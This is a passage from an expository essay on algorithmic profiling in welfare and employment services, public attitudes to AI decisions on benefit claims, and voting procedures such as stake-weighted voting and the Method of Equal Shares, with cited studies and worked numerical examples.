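| A | Above 66% for at least 3 months' work in the next 7 months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | The most |
| C | Below 25% for at least 6 months' work in the next 2 years | Less from the AMS, and supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not significantly improve the job prospects of groups A and C. This is an argument from expected benefit, but the model predicted each person's chance of finding work, not how much a programme would change it. Two people in group C could have the same score even if a training course would help one of them a great deal and the other not at all. The AMS therefore directed expensive programmes away from the people in greatest need without estimating who would benefit most.

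Public criticism focused on gender. The published example of the model gave women a lower score and counted care obligations only against women. The head of the AMS replied that care obligations had hardly any measurable effect on men's job prospects, and the agency said that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. A lower score could get a woman near the upper cut-off more support by moving her from group A to group B, but a woman near the lower cut-off could lose that support by being moved from B to C.

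Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested the variant for young adults on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. They rebuilt it from published coefficients because the AMS had not released the actual procedure. The system sorted this age group into only groups A and B, so the harmful error was to wrongly predict that someone would find work soon and therefore deny her support.

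The model correctly classified 67 percent of the people in the test. A model that put everyone in group B would have been right just as often, because about two-thirds of the people tested did not find work in time. Half of the people the model placed in group A did not find work, although the official documentation implied that only 27 percent would be wrongly placed there. The model also correctly identified only 15 percent of those who did find work, so the AMS would have offered support to most of the people who could manage without it.

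In this younger group, being female raised the score. The audit's figures imply that the model put about 21 percent of women and 2 percent of men in group A. Young women in the sample found work more often than young men, but by only 9 percentage points. Among people who did not find work, the fraction wrongly placed in group A was 19 points higher for women than for men.

The evidence on gender is weaker than it appears from these percentages. The researchers tested the model on 30 percent of the sample, about 200 people, and it placed only around 20 of them in group A. Some participants may also have received help from the AMS during the study, which would have changed their chances of finding work.

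Achterhold and colleagues then adjusted the model's decisions to equalise error rates. The gap between the shares of women and men wrongly denied support fell from 19 to 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 64 percent. They conclude that such corrections can make a system fairer with little loss of accuracy. But the share of all people in need whom the model wrongly placed in group A rose from 7 to 11 percent. Since the gap shrank while the overall share rose, more men must have lost support they needed.

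The model never went into nationwide use. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a few months before the planned launch, and a court annulled the ban in September 2025. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had deleted everything after the ban, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and that its head said it would not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nevertheless describes the ruling as support for the tool's continued use.

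### When a more accurate ranking widens the gap

One might expect a more accurate model than Austria's to reduce the differences between groups. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show that it can do the opposite when there is very little to give out. They assume two groups whose needs follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages. The agency sees a score made up partly of real need and partly of random noise, and helps everyone above a cut-off. When it helps very few people, the ratio between the two groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

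**e^(t × ρ × Δ)**

where t is the cut-off, ρ is how closely the score follows real need (from 0 to 1), and Δ is the difference in average need. Scarcity raises t and accuracy raises ρ. Because the formula multiplies them, each makes the effect of the other stronger.

The table applies their set-up to two equally large groups whose average needs differ by half a standard deviation. Group A is needier.

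| Fraction of people helped | Perfect score (ρ = 1) | Noisy score (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% of A, 40% of B (ratio 1.5) | 54% of A, 46% of B (ratio 1.2) |
| 5% | 7.4% of A, 2.6% of B (ratio 2.9) | 6.0% of A, 4.0% of B (ratio 1.5) |
| 1% | 1.6% of A, 0.4% of B (ratio 3.9) | 1.3% of A, 0.7% of B (ratio 1.7) |

Noise in the score keeps the groups' chances of getting help closer together because some places go to people who do not need them most. If an agency uses a perfect score to choose 5 percent of a single group, the people it helps are on average 2.1 standard deviations above the group's average need. With the noisy score, they are only 0.8 above it.

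A wider gap between groups is therefore not obviously harmful. Moon and colleagues also use American data on breast cancer, where their model predicted an average five-year risk of death of 42 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients. If a programme took the 5 percent of patients at highest risk, it would select 8.8 percent of the Black patients and 4.5 percent of the white patients. If the programme offers faster treatment, a more accurate ranking gives more of it to the group that dies more often, and making the scores less precise would reduce the amount that group receives.

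The other example, from a Toronto child welfare agency, is more troubling. A language model scored how often the case notes on each of 583 families failed to show progress towards the family's goals. At the same level of scarcity, the agency would single out 9.1 percent of families in the inner city and 3.2 percent of those further out. Closer attention from the agency may mean support, but a family may also experience it as a threat. The score could also reflect how caseworkers write their notes, not just how families are doing.

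In both cases, the researchers varied accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores. They did not compare real models of different quality, whose errors might be larger for one group than another. Their results are good evidence of how ranking magnifies a difference in scores, but they can't show whether the difference is real.

For agencies that find the gap unacceptable, Moon and colleagues suggest holding a lottery among everyone above a certain score. This makes most sense when the model cannot reliably rank those people by risk. If it can, the agency is knowingly giving someone in greater danger the same chance of help as someone in less danger.

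### Ranking by need and the size of the budget

The best argument for ranking by need is that refusing to rank does not create more places. In the earlier example, a lottery for the 10 places would on average leave 18 of the 20 most urgent people homeless, while people who could have waited moved in. Moon and Guha accept that lotteries and waiting lists may be fairer as procedures, but note that they can be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute than others'. Ranking by need also protects people, such as Austria's group C, who would be passed over if help went where it brought the largest benefit.

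Critics of ranking object that it turns a budget decision into a technical one. Once a city has a score, officials and engineers can spend years on its accuracy and fairness while the number of flats stays the same. Moon and Guha connect this to the idea that efficiency means "doing more with less", and mention the cuts by the US Department of Government Efficiency in 2025. Allhutter and colleagues make a related criticism of the Austrian system, which described unemployment through the characteristics of individual jobseekers and so obscured wider causes and remedies.

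This objection is stronger against how governments use rankings than against ranking itself. A ranking can also expose a shortage, if the agency publishes how many people in the most urgent category it turned away. Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies report how the gap between groups would change at different levels of supply, which would show a council the effects of a cut before it votes. In the housing example, even a perfect score leaves 10 of the 20 most urgent people without a home because there are only 10 places, and 10 more places would house them all.

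## What benefit claimants and the wider public want

When a council votes on how many homes to fund or how a benefits office checks claims, it answers mostly to people who use neither service. The council can rely on public opinion if those voters want much the same things as applicants, or can at least tell what applicants want. Researchers have tested both conditions for benefit decisions.

### Faster decisions and more wrongful rejections

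In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. They asked respondents about AI programs that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. The British study concerned Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes.

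| | US representative sample | UK balanced sample | US choice experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 (20% claimants) | 1,462 (48% claimants) | 800 (50% claimants) |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by the AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
| Extra wrongful rejections | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50%, relative to a rate of 30% |
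| Task | Rate 36 trade-offs from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) | Rate 20 trade-offs on the same scale | Choose between two AI programs 30 times |

In each study, about half of the participants gave their own view and the others took the perspective of the other group.

On average, the Americans in the first study would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and the British participants would accept 5 points more. A week is an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one, so both groups would accept about 0.2 points more for each 1 percent cut in the wait.

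The choice experiment also produced a figure of 0.2, but its percentages were relative. A rate "10% higher" than 30 percent was 33 percent, so each extra 1 percent added only 0.3 of a percentage point. The matching figures may mean that people respond more to the size of the printed percentage than to the number of families an agency would wrongly turn away, though the match could be a coincidence, since the studies differed in other ways too. An agency should therefore not treat 2.4 or 5 points per week as a trade-off the public has accepted.

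Participants cared about more than speed and accuracy. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the British participants still leaned slightly towards the public servants, with an average answer of 45.4. The trade-offs that put people off the AI also tended to lower their stated trust in the government, among both claimants and non-claimants.

### The gap between claimants and non-claimants

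In all 36 American trade-offs and all 20 British ones, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The gap averaged 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain.

An average of the whole public hides most of this gap. If N is the average answer of non-claimants in the American sample, the average for everyone is

**0.8 × N + 0.2 × (N − 5.9) = N − 1.2**

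The overall average is therefore 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 points from the claimants' view. If only 5 percent of the sample had been claimants, the distances would have been 0.3 and 5.6. Surveying more people would make the average more precise but would not move it closer to the claimants' view.

The gaps are modest, however. In the British study, answers to the question about equal performance had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the gap between the groups. If answers were normally distributed with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 percent of the time. The published regression results imply that being a claimant lowered willingness about as much as 3 extra percentage points of wrongful rejections.

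A gap of this size matters most when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose non-claimants average 53 and claimants 47.1. The American sample would then average 51.8, and a government that followed that average would adopt the AI even though claimants leaned against it. If non-claimants averaged 70, both groups would favour the AI, and the gap would not change the decision.

The wording of the questions probably does not explain the gap between claimants and non-claimants. Claimants imagined their own application, while non-claimants imagined that of someone else in their city. But the researchers asked some non-claimants to imagine applying themselves instead, and this group gave almost the same answers as the other non-claimants.

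### Guessing what the other group wants

The same answers show how accurately each group predicted the other's views. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points. In Britain, the researchers paid participants 3 pence for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants were off by only 0.9 points, an error that could be due to chance.

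Subtracting these errors from the true gaps shows how large a gap each group expected.

| | United States | Britain, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Gap that non-claimants expected | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gap that claimants expected | 1.1 | 4.8 |

In the American study, both groups mostly assumed that the other thought as they did. The margins of error overlap, so this study alone does not establish that claimants are better at predicting. The study was also exploratory. In an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), the researchers note that they had not preregistered it, meaning they had not published their predictions in advance. The British evidence is stronger because the researchers had preregistered the prediction that non-claimants would guess badly.

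The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants in Britain predicted claimants' views better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon. A councillor who once lived on benefits may therefore be no better than other councillors at judging what current claimants think. However, participants could earn no more than 60 pence for 20 correct predictions, so it is hard to say how well people would do if they had a strong reason to find out what claimants want.

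### What the choice experiment complicates

The third study does not support the idea that claimants are reluctant because they have a greater fear of wrongful rejection. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

| Effect on the chance of choosing a program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
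|---|---|---|
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 points | +19 points |
| Wrongful rejections 50% higher | −58 points | −64 points |

Overall, claimants accepted fewer wrongful rejections for each day saved than non-claimants did because they gave speed about half as much weight. They also gave wrongful rejections about 9 percent less weight. The low weight on speed is surprising, since a claimant with no savings would seem to need the money soonest. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants overlook, but the experiment did not identify them. It compared only AI programs, so it also can't show whether claimants would rather deal with a person.

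The guesses were less one-sided this time. Non-claimants overestimated the weight that claimants gave to speed by 8.2 points and to accuracy by 4.9. Claimants guessed the weight that non-claimants gave to speed fairly well but underestimated the weight they gave to accuracy by 8.0 points. So the claim that claimants understand the majority better than the majority understands them holds for speed but not clearly for accuracy.

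The British study also tested whether a right of appeal would reassure people. The researchers told some participants that a claimant could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. The participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust, which the paper's analysis of preferences does not support. A sentence about a hypothetical appeal is a weak test, though, because it doesn't include how long an appeal takes or how often claimants win.

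### Choosing a rule without knowing your position

Claimants and non-claimants know which group they are in, so their answers mix ideas of fairness with self-interest. Some experiments try to separate the two by making people choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them. This is a laboratory version of the veil of ignorance. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise average utility.

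The best-known series is by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*. Groups of students in Canada, the United States and Poland, usually five at a time, discussed four rules for distributing income:

- Make the lowest income as high as possible.
- Make the average income as high as possible.
- Make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.
- Make the average as high as possible while limiting the distance between the highest and lowest incomes.

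In the basic version, the group's rule determined an income distribution, and the researchers randomly assigned each student a place in it and paid them accordingly. If the group could not agree unanimously, the researchers picked a distribution at random. Of the 81 groups whose choices they compare, 78 percent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average income with no conditions, and one chose to make the lowest income as high as possible.

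The recorded discussions help explain this. Students did not want anyone to go hungry, but they worried that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work, and many wanted to keep the chance of earning a lot. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared the choice to fire insurance. People buy insurance to rule out a calamity, which is different from making the worst outcome as good as possible.

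Neither Rawls nor Harsanyi predicted this rule, and it doesn't specify how high the minimum should be. In the five-person town discussed earlier, guaranteeing everyone a utility of 3 selects policy B, and guaranteeing 4 selects policy C. The student groups also disagreed about the level. The average minimum was about $10,300 to $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, just above the $10,000 poverty line used for comparison. It was about $19,700 in Poland.

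Later experiments have also found little support for Rawls's principle. Teng, Yang and Wang cite two in which 13.7 and 9 percent of participants behaved as it requires.

A more recent project, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues' *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), seems to point to the opposite conclusion. It recruited 2,508 people for a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of different quality. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the richest. Some participants chose between these two principles before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

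In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who did. In the second study, which had 890 participants, not knowing multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field had made this choice, about 72 percent of those who did not know would have made it too.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Weidinger and colleagues offered only two options. Someone who wanted both a guaranteed minimum and a high average could not choose that combination, and might well have picked help for the worst-off as the nearest alternative. The wording may also have mattered. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the principles' descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil of ignorance no longer had a significant effect. That study had only 235 participants,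 so it might have missed a smaller effect.

Weidinger and colleagues also asked whether people would stand by their choice once it no longer suited them. In the second study, they looked at participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and then received a good field for an imaginary further round. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66 percent kept the principle, compared with 30 percent of the others. The design partly explains this gap, because the others had known that they had a poor field when they chose. Many had probably been helping themselves and had no reason to continue. Participants also gave up nothing by keeping the principle, since the further round was imaginary.

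The participants' explanations suggest that they were not only being cautious. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people wrote these explanations after choosing, and some may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons.

### Which fairness measure people prefer

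The veil experiments are about income or help, not the statistics that engineers compare across groups. In surveys about those statistics, people's preferences vary with the decision being made. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such surveys. People preferred equalized odds in one on predicting child maltreatment and equal false positive rates in another on bail.

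*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018) reports that people favoured dividing loan money in proportion to applicants' repayment rates. A lender who cared only about repayment would give it all to the most reliable applicant, so participants accepted a lower expected return to spread the money more widely. The researchers describe this as support for "calibrated fairness", a rule for dividing a resource that is different from the calibration of scores.

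When people can choose from a longer list, they often pick measures that engineers seldom use. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit decisions, participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. They chose it 31 times, chose equal opportunity 20 times, and wrote their own rule 28 times. One participant applied a different measure to each of four applicant characteristics, including equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. An agency that asks the public to choose one measure for a whole system may therefore be framing the choice differently from how people would frame it themselves.

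Most people do agree on a more general idea, that algorithms should treat similar people alike whatever their group. Lima and colleagues gave 1,193 Americans descriptions of algorithms that help to decide who gets a job interview or bail. Both liberals and conservatives approved of an algorithm that met this standard and rejected one that favoured historically privileged groups. But this agreement does little to settle disputes like the one over COMPAS, because nearly every measure in that dispute has supporters who say that it treats similar people alike.

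Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated such an algorithm about as highly as a neutral one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as one that favoured the privileged. For bail, people who were not white approved of such an algorithm much more than white people did. Telling participants that hiring or bail had been systematically unjust made no significant difference.

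Averaging across participants can matter more for bail decisions than it did for benefit claims. Across the whole sample, people rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised defendants about as badly as the one that favoured privileged defendants. But about two-thirds of the participants in the project were white, and a sample with a different racial mix could have given different average ratings.

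### How much efficiency people would give up

People who support equality between groups may still be unwilling to give up much accuracy for it. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared support for a more accurate algorithm that ignored group membership with support for one that reduced differences in outcomes between groups. Support for the second fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

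Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, found even less interest in equal error rates. About 9,000 respondents chose between decision makers who released defendants before trial or approved loans. They gave the most weight to efficiency (a low rate of crime or default) and the least to the gap between white and minority false positive rates.

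That is weaker evidence against equality than it seems. The descriptions listed the two false positive rates separately, so respondents had to work out the difference themselves. Also, someone who only wanted fewer false positives among minority defendants would have had no reason to value a smaller difference for its own sake, since raising the white rate would reduce the difference too.

People seem more willing to give up efficiency for equality when the options describe help for particular people. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, studied online advertisements for food aid in California. Enrolling Spanish speakers cost more, so using the budget to maximise total enrolments meant enrolling disproportionately few of them. The researchers surveyed 1,532 Americans, who generally preferred to enrol fewer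 people in total if that meant enrolling more Spanish speakers.

Opinion is more evenly split on whether scarce help should go to those in greatest need or those who would benefit most. Kube, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Just Resource Allocation?*, asked non-experts which of two homeless households should receive housing. Of 179 people given no instructions about the goal, 94 mostly chose the household that would benefit more and 67 the more vulnerable one. Some people who had favoured the vulnerable switched when they saw a model's predictions of the outcomes. An agency that shows people such predictions when consulting them may therefore change their answers.

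Lotteries have little support. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. Parents rated an algorithm as fairer than a counsellor's judgement, parents' requests, fixed rules or a lottery, and their preference for the algorithm over a lottery was especially strong. This is a problem for the proposal to draw lots among everyone above a certain score.

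The overall result again combines opposing views. Parents with lower incomes and less education put more trust in the personal knowledge of counsellors and parents, while better-off parents preferred the algorithm. This may seem surprising, because schools tend to respond more readily to assertive middle-class parents, which gives poorer parents a reason to welcome an impersonal system. When Johnson and Zhang then described a way in which the algorithm was biased against disadvantaged students, most parents who had thought it fairer turned against it. Opposition was strongest among the parents whose children would lose most.

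These surveys may be inconsistent partly because of how people think about public services. Meier (2023), in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs*, concludes that citizens generally judge effectiveness, efficiency and equity directly and intuitively, without calculating how much of one they would give up for another. If so, people asked for an exchange rate may come up with a figure only because the survey requires one.

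### From preferences to a rule

As with the choice of α, a survey can support a rule only if we also assume something about why people's preferences matter. Few people would conclude that the algorithm that favoured privileged groups was fair, even if Lima and colleagues' participants had approved of it.

Preferences might be treated as evidence of how a decision affects people. Claimants know what it is like to wait for a benefit or lose one, so their answers can correct an official's estimate of the utilities. An agency that had assumed claimants wanted speed above all could learn from the choice experiment that it was probably wrong. On this view, non-claimants' guesses about claimants deserve little weight because they are often mistaken. But claimants can also be mistaken, for example about how many errors public servants make, and better evidence about the harm could outweigh their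 answers.

Another assumption is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, in which case the size of the gap between claimants and non-claimants matters much less. A 6-point gap is a weak reason to expect that consulting claimants would change many policies. But if claimants have a right to take part, they have it even when they agree with everyone else, just as voters keep their right to vote when they agree with the majority.

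The veil experiments assume that a rule is just if impartial people would choose it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept this, but they say that near-agreement is not enough unless the students were reasoning impartially. They therefore checked whether the choices merely reflected the students' backgrounds, and found similar choices in Poland and North America despite large differences in attitudes. That makes the result more credible as a finding about impartial choice, but it can't persuade someone who thinks people are entitled to what they earn regardless of what others would have agreed to behind the veil. Weidinger and colleagues say that evidence of this kind can inform a debate about values but cannot settle it.

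The answers also depend on the wording and the options, so an agency that consults the public should at least describe the choice in numbers of people. "Five percent more errors" could mean that 50 more families in every 1,000 lose a benefit they are owed, or only 5 more if the agency already wrongly rejects 100 of them. If the agency also publishes claimants' answers separately from everyone else's, the council can see a disagreement that the average would hide.

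## Decision procedures that give minorities and affected people more say

A council that knows claimants disagree with everyone else still has to decide how much weight to give their view. Under majority rule, each claimant gets one vote, like everyone else. The usual defence is that this treats people as equals, because nobody's interests or judgement officially matter more than anyone else's.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reply that equal votes show equal respect only when people have about the same amount at stake. If one person could lose her home and others a few euros, equal votes let people who are hardly affected overrule someone with far more to lose. They propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is an effect on someone's interests, so feeling strongly about a question does not give someone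 extra votes.

Democracies already roughly match people's say in a decision to their stake in it. Only the residents of a town vote on its swimming pool, although strict equality would give everyone on earth a vote. Freedom of thought leaves each person's beliefs up to them, because only they have a real stake in those beliefs. In national elections, where stakes are roughly equal, the principle gives each person one vote.

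Brighouse and Fleurbaey call their principle proportionality, but it gives people influence in line with their stake in a decision, whereas the proportional procedures discussed so far give each group influence in line with its size. The principle does not automatically favour the worst-off. A landlord with fifty flats may have more at stake in a rent freeze than any of his tenants, and would then get more say than any of them.

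### How weighted votes work

Weighting votes by stakes can produce the largest total utility, but it can also build in priority for the worse-off. In a vote between options x and y, Brighouse and Fleurbaey give person i's vote the weight

**|f(uᵢ(x)) − f(uᵢ(y))|**

where f is the function that a prioritarian applies to utilities. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is the option with the larger sum of f(u). This holds because the weight on one side minus the weight on the other equals the difference between the two sums. Rankings based on a sum can't run in a circle, so the method also avoids majority cycles.

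In the five-person town, policy B gives the three non-claimants 5 each, Rosa 9 and Tom 3, while policy C gives everyone 4, so only Tom prefers C. The table shows each person's share of the total voting weight.

| Weights | Each non-claimant | Rosa | Tom | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 20% | 20% | 20% | B |
| Stakes in utility (α = 0) | 11% | 56% | 11% | B |
| Strong priority (α = 5) | 12% | 20% | 44% | B |
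| Stronger priority (α = 6) | 11% | 16% | 52% | C |

In the second and fourth rows, one person holds more than half of the weight and so decides alone. The official who sets the weights must also know everyone's utilities and choose α, and the town's disagreement was mostly about these matters.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a vote is still necessary, because stakes measure how much a decision affects people but not which option is better for them. This is a good answer when officials can see who is affected but not what they want. Residents along a planned tram line all have a lot at stake, for example, but only some of them want the tram. The answer is weaker for fraud screening, since nearly every claimant would rather avoid an investigation.

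### Measuring stakes

The vote weights need not be exact. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a city where 10 percent of residents are renters who could lose their homes and 90 percent are homeowners. Allowing taller buildings is worth 100 to each renter, and blocking them is worth 1 to each owner. For every 100 residents, building is worth 1,000 in total and blocking it 90, but the owners win an ordinary vote. The renters win if each of their votes counts more than nine times as much as an owner's. An official who weighted renters' votes at 10 or 1,000 times an owner's, instead of 100, would therefore get the same result.

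If building were worth only 10 to each renter, an official who estimated 8 would choose wrongly, but the choice would still achieve nine-tenths of the possible total. Flanigan and colleagues prove a similar result in general. When voters choose among m options and the city knows their stakes, counting first choices weighted by those stakes guarantees at least 1/m of the largest possible total. If the estimates are off by some factor, the guarantee weakens by the same factor. A rule that ignores stakes and does not use chance can't guarantee any fraction of the total.

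They also concede that a city may be unable to make a publicly acceptable case for giving one group extra votes, and the losing side can always blame its loss on those extra votes.

Giving extra votes to the worst-off, rather than to the most affected, requires a list of the worst-off. A benefits agency knows who claims benefits, but not who gave up applying or was too afraid to try. It may not know who has relatives able to support them. A register of people with extra votes would also publicly label them as badly off, which some would find humiliating.

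In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) accept weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake, but reject giving extra weight to disadvantaged voters. They argue that people disagree about what justice requires, and that basing the weights on one theory of justice settles the disagreement before anyone votes. Badly off voters might also use their extra votes to support policies that make them worse off.

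These objections are serious. Angell and Huseby also object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme would give a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects more weight than a comfortable person whose life plans depend on it. This objection is not serious, because the formula above normally gives anyone whom a decision barely affects a weight close to zero. Angell and Huseby have trouble keeping disadvantage out of their own scheme, too. When they consider whether rich people with many investments would gain votes, they reply that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, which brings back a form of priority for the badly off.

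### The risk of a veto

Angell and Huseby accept that one person may control a decision. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to one person and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, because each person has more at stake in one proposal than the other two have together. Everyone then gets what matters most to them. But if an official overestimates someone's stake, that person can impose a large loss on everyone else.

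A formal veto is cruder because it ignores the size of the stakes. Suppose Rosa and Tom can each block any change that makes them worse off. The town starts with policy A, which gives them 2 each, and both would accept a move to B or C. But Rosa would then block a move from B to C, and Tom would block one from C to B, so whoever makes the first proposal decides which policy the town keeps. *Voting Squared* (2015) says that supermajorities, weighted votes and other traditional protections for minorities also create problems, such as gridlock or corruption.

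The article's alternative is quadratic voting, in which casting v votes on a question uses v² credits. Ten votes use 100 credits and one vote uses 1, so people cast many votes only on questions that matter a great deal to them. Suppose everyone in the city of renters and homeowners has 100 credits to use on several local questions. If each renter uses all 100 on the building question and each owner uses 1, the renters win by 100 votes to 90 for every 100 residents. If each owner instead uses 4 credits to cast two votes, the owners win by 180 to 100.

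Flanigan and colleagues analyse a similar idea, in which voters divide a fixed amount of voting power among several elections. Officials do not have to estimate people's stakes under these methods, but the methods work best when everyone has about the same amount at stake overall. A woman who depends on the city for her home, income and care has more at stake than a homeowner, but she gets the same total voting power. She has to spread it over all three, while he can save his for the one question that affects his property.

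Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal but asking voters to weigh each person's claims in proportion to how much the decision affects that person. This would not require a register or a veto, but voters would have to know what others have at stake, and the survey of benefit claimants suggests that non-claimants often guess wrong.

### The Method of Equal Shares

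Several towns have given minorities more influence in participatory budgeting without estimating anyone's stake. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of the public budget. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, call this rule majoritarian because the largest group of voters can take the whole budget.

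Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six of them support two projects that cost 50 each, and the other four support one project that costs 40. Counting votes funds both of the larger group's projects and leaves four people with nothing. The Method of Equal Shares works as follows:

1. Each voter gets an equal virtual share of the budget, which is 10.
2. The method finds the projects whose supporters can pay for them. The six voters have 60 between them, enough for either of their projects, and the four have 40, exactly enough for theirs.
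3. Of these, it funds the project for which each supporter pays the smallest fraction of the cost. Each of the six would pay a sixth of a project, and each of the four would pay a quarter, so one of the larger group's projects comes first.
4. Each of the six pays 8.33 and has 1.67 left. Together they have 10, which is not enough for their second project.
5. The method repeats these steps with the money that remains. The four voters pay 10 each and get their project.

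| | Counting votes | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Funded projects that each of the six supports | 2 | 1 |
| Funded projects that each of the four supports | 0 | 1 |
| Total over all ten voters | 12 | 10 |
| Money spent | 100 | 90 |

Leftover money, like the 10 here, is a common problem with the method. Towns usually deal with it by repeating the calculation with larger virtual shares as long as the winning projects still fit the real budget. That doesn't help in this example, because the six could afford their second project only if everyone's share rose to 16.67, and the three projects together would cost 140, which is over the budget. In a large town with many cheap projects, repeating the calculation usually uses up most of the money.

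Equal Shares is a proportional procedure and gives no priority to disadvantaged people. The four voters get a project because they make up 40 percent of the electorate and agree with one another. The result would be the same if they owned the four largest houses in town. If they were the four poorest residents but each wanted a different project costing 40, none of them could pay for one. People who don't vote get no share of the budget.

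*Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how someone can still lose out under Equal Shares. Ten voters share a budget of 10. Choosing projects by vote count leaves four voters without any project they support, while Equal Shares leaves only one. She supports two projects. The first costs more than its supporters can afford, and the second costs 2, but she is its only supporter and has only 1. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off would require the town to find out how badly off she is.

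### Equal Shares in real budgets

Three towns used the method in 2023.

| | Wieliczka, Poland | Aarau, Switzerland | Świecie, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 złoty |
| Voters | 6,586 | About 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Projects funded | 30 of 64 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 22 |
| Projects each voter had to support | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 3 |

In Aarau, the usual rule would have funded only 7 projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on the method's website, the winners came from every district, whereas the usual rule would have funded only projects that were city-wide or in the centre. This comparison applies both rules to the same ballots, but people might have proposed and supported different projects under the usual rule. Aarau had told residents that cheap projects would need fewer votes, and the city's final report, *Abschlussbericht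 zur Stadtidee*, describes involving neighbourhood associations from the start.

*Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 18 percent of voters in Wieliczka got none of the projects they had voted for, and that 28 percent would have got none under the usual rule. It also reports that the usual rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. The team includes the inventors of the method Wieliczka used, but anyone can check the comparison from the ballots.

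Half of Wieliczka's voters supported only one project, and their shares of the budget were useless if that project lost. Świecie therefore required voters to choose at least three. It also excluded any project whose percentage of the vote was less than a third of its percentage of the budget. This rule excluded a project that would have taken 48.2 percent of the budget, because it needed votes from 16.1 percent of voters and got 14.7 percent, according to *Świecie 2023*.

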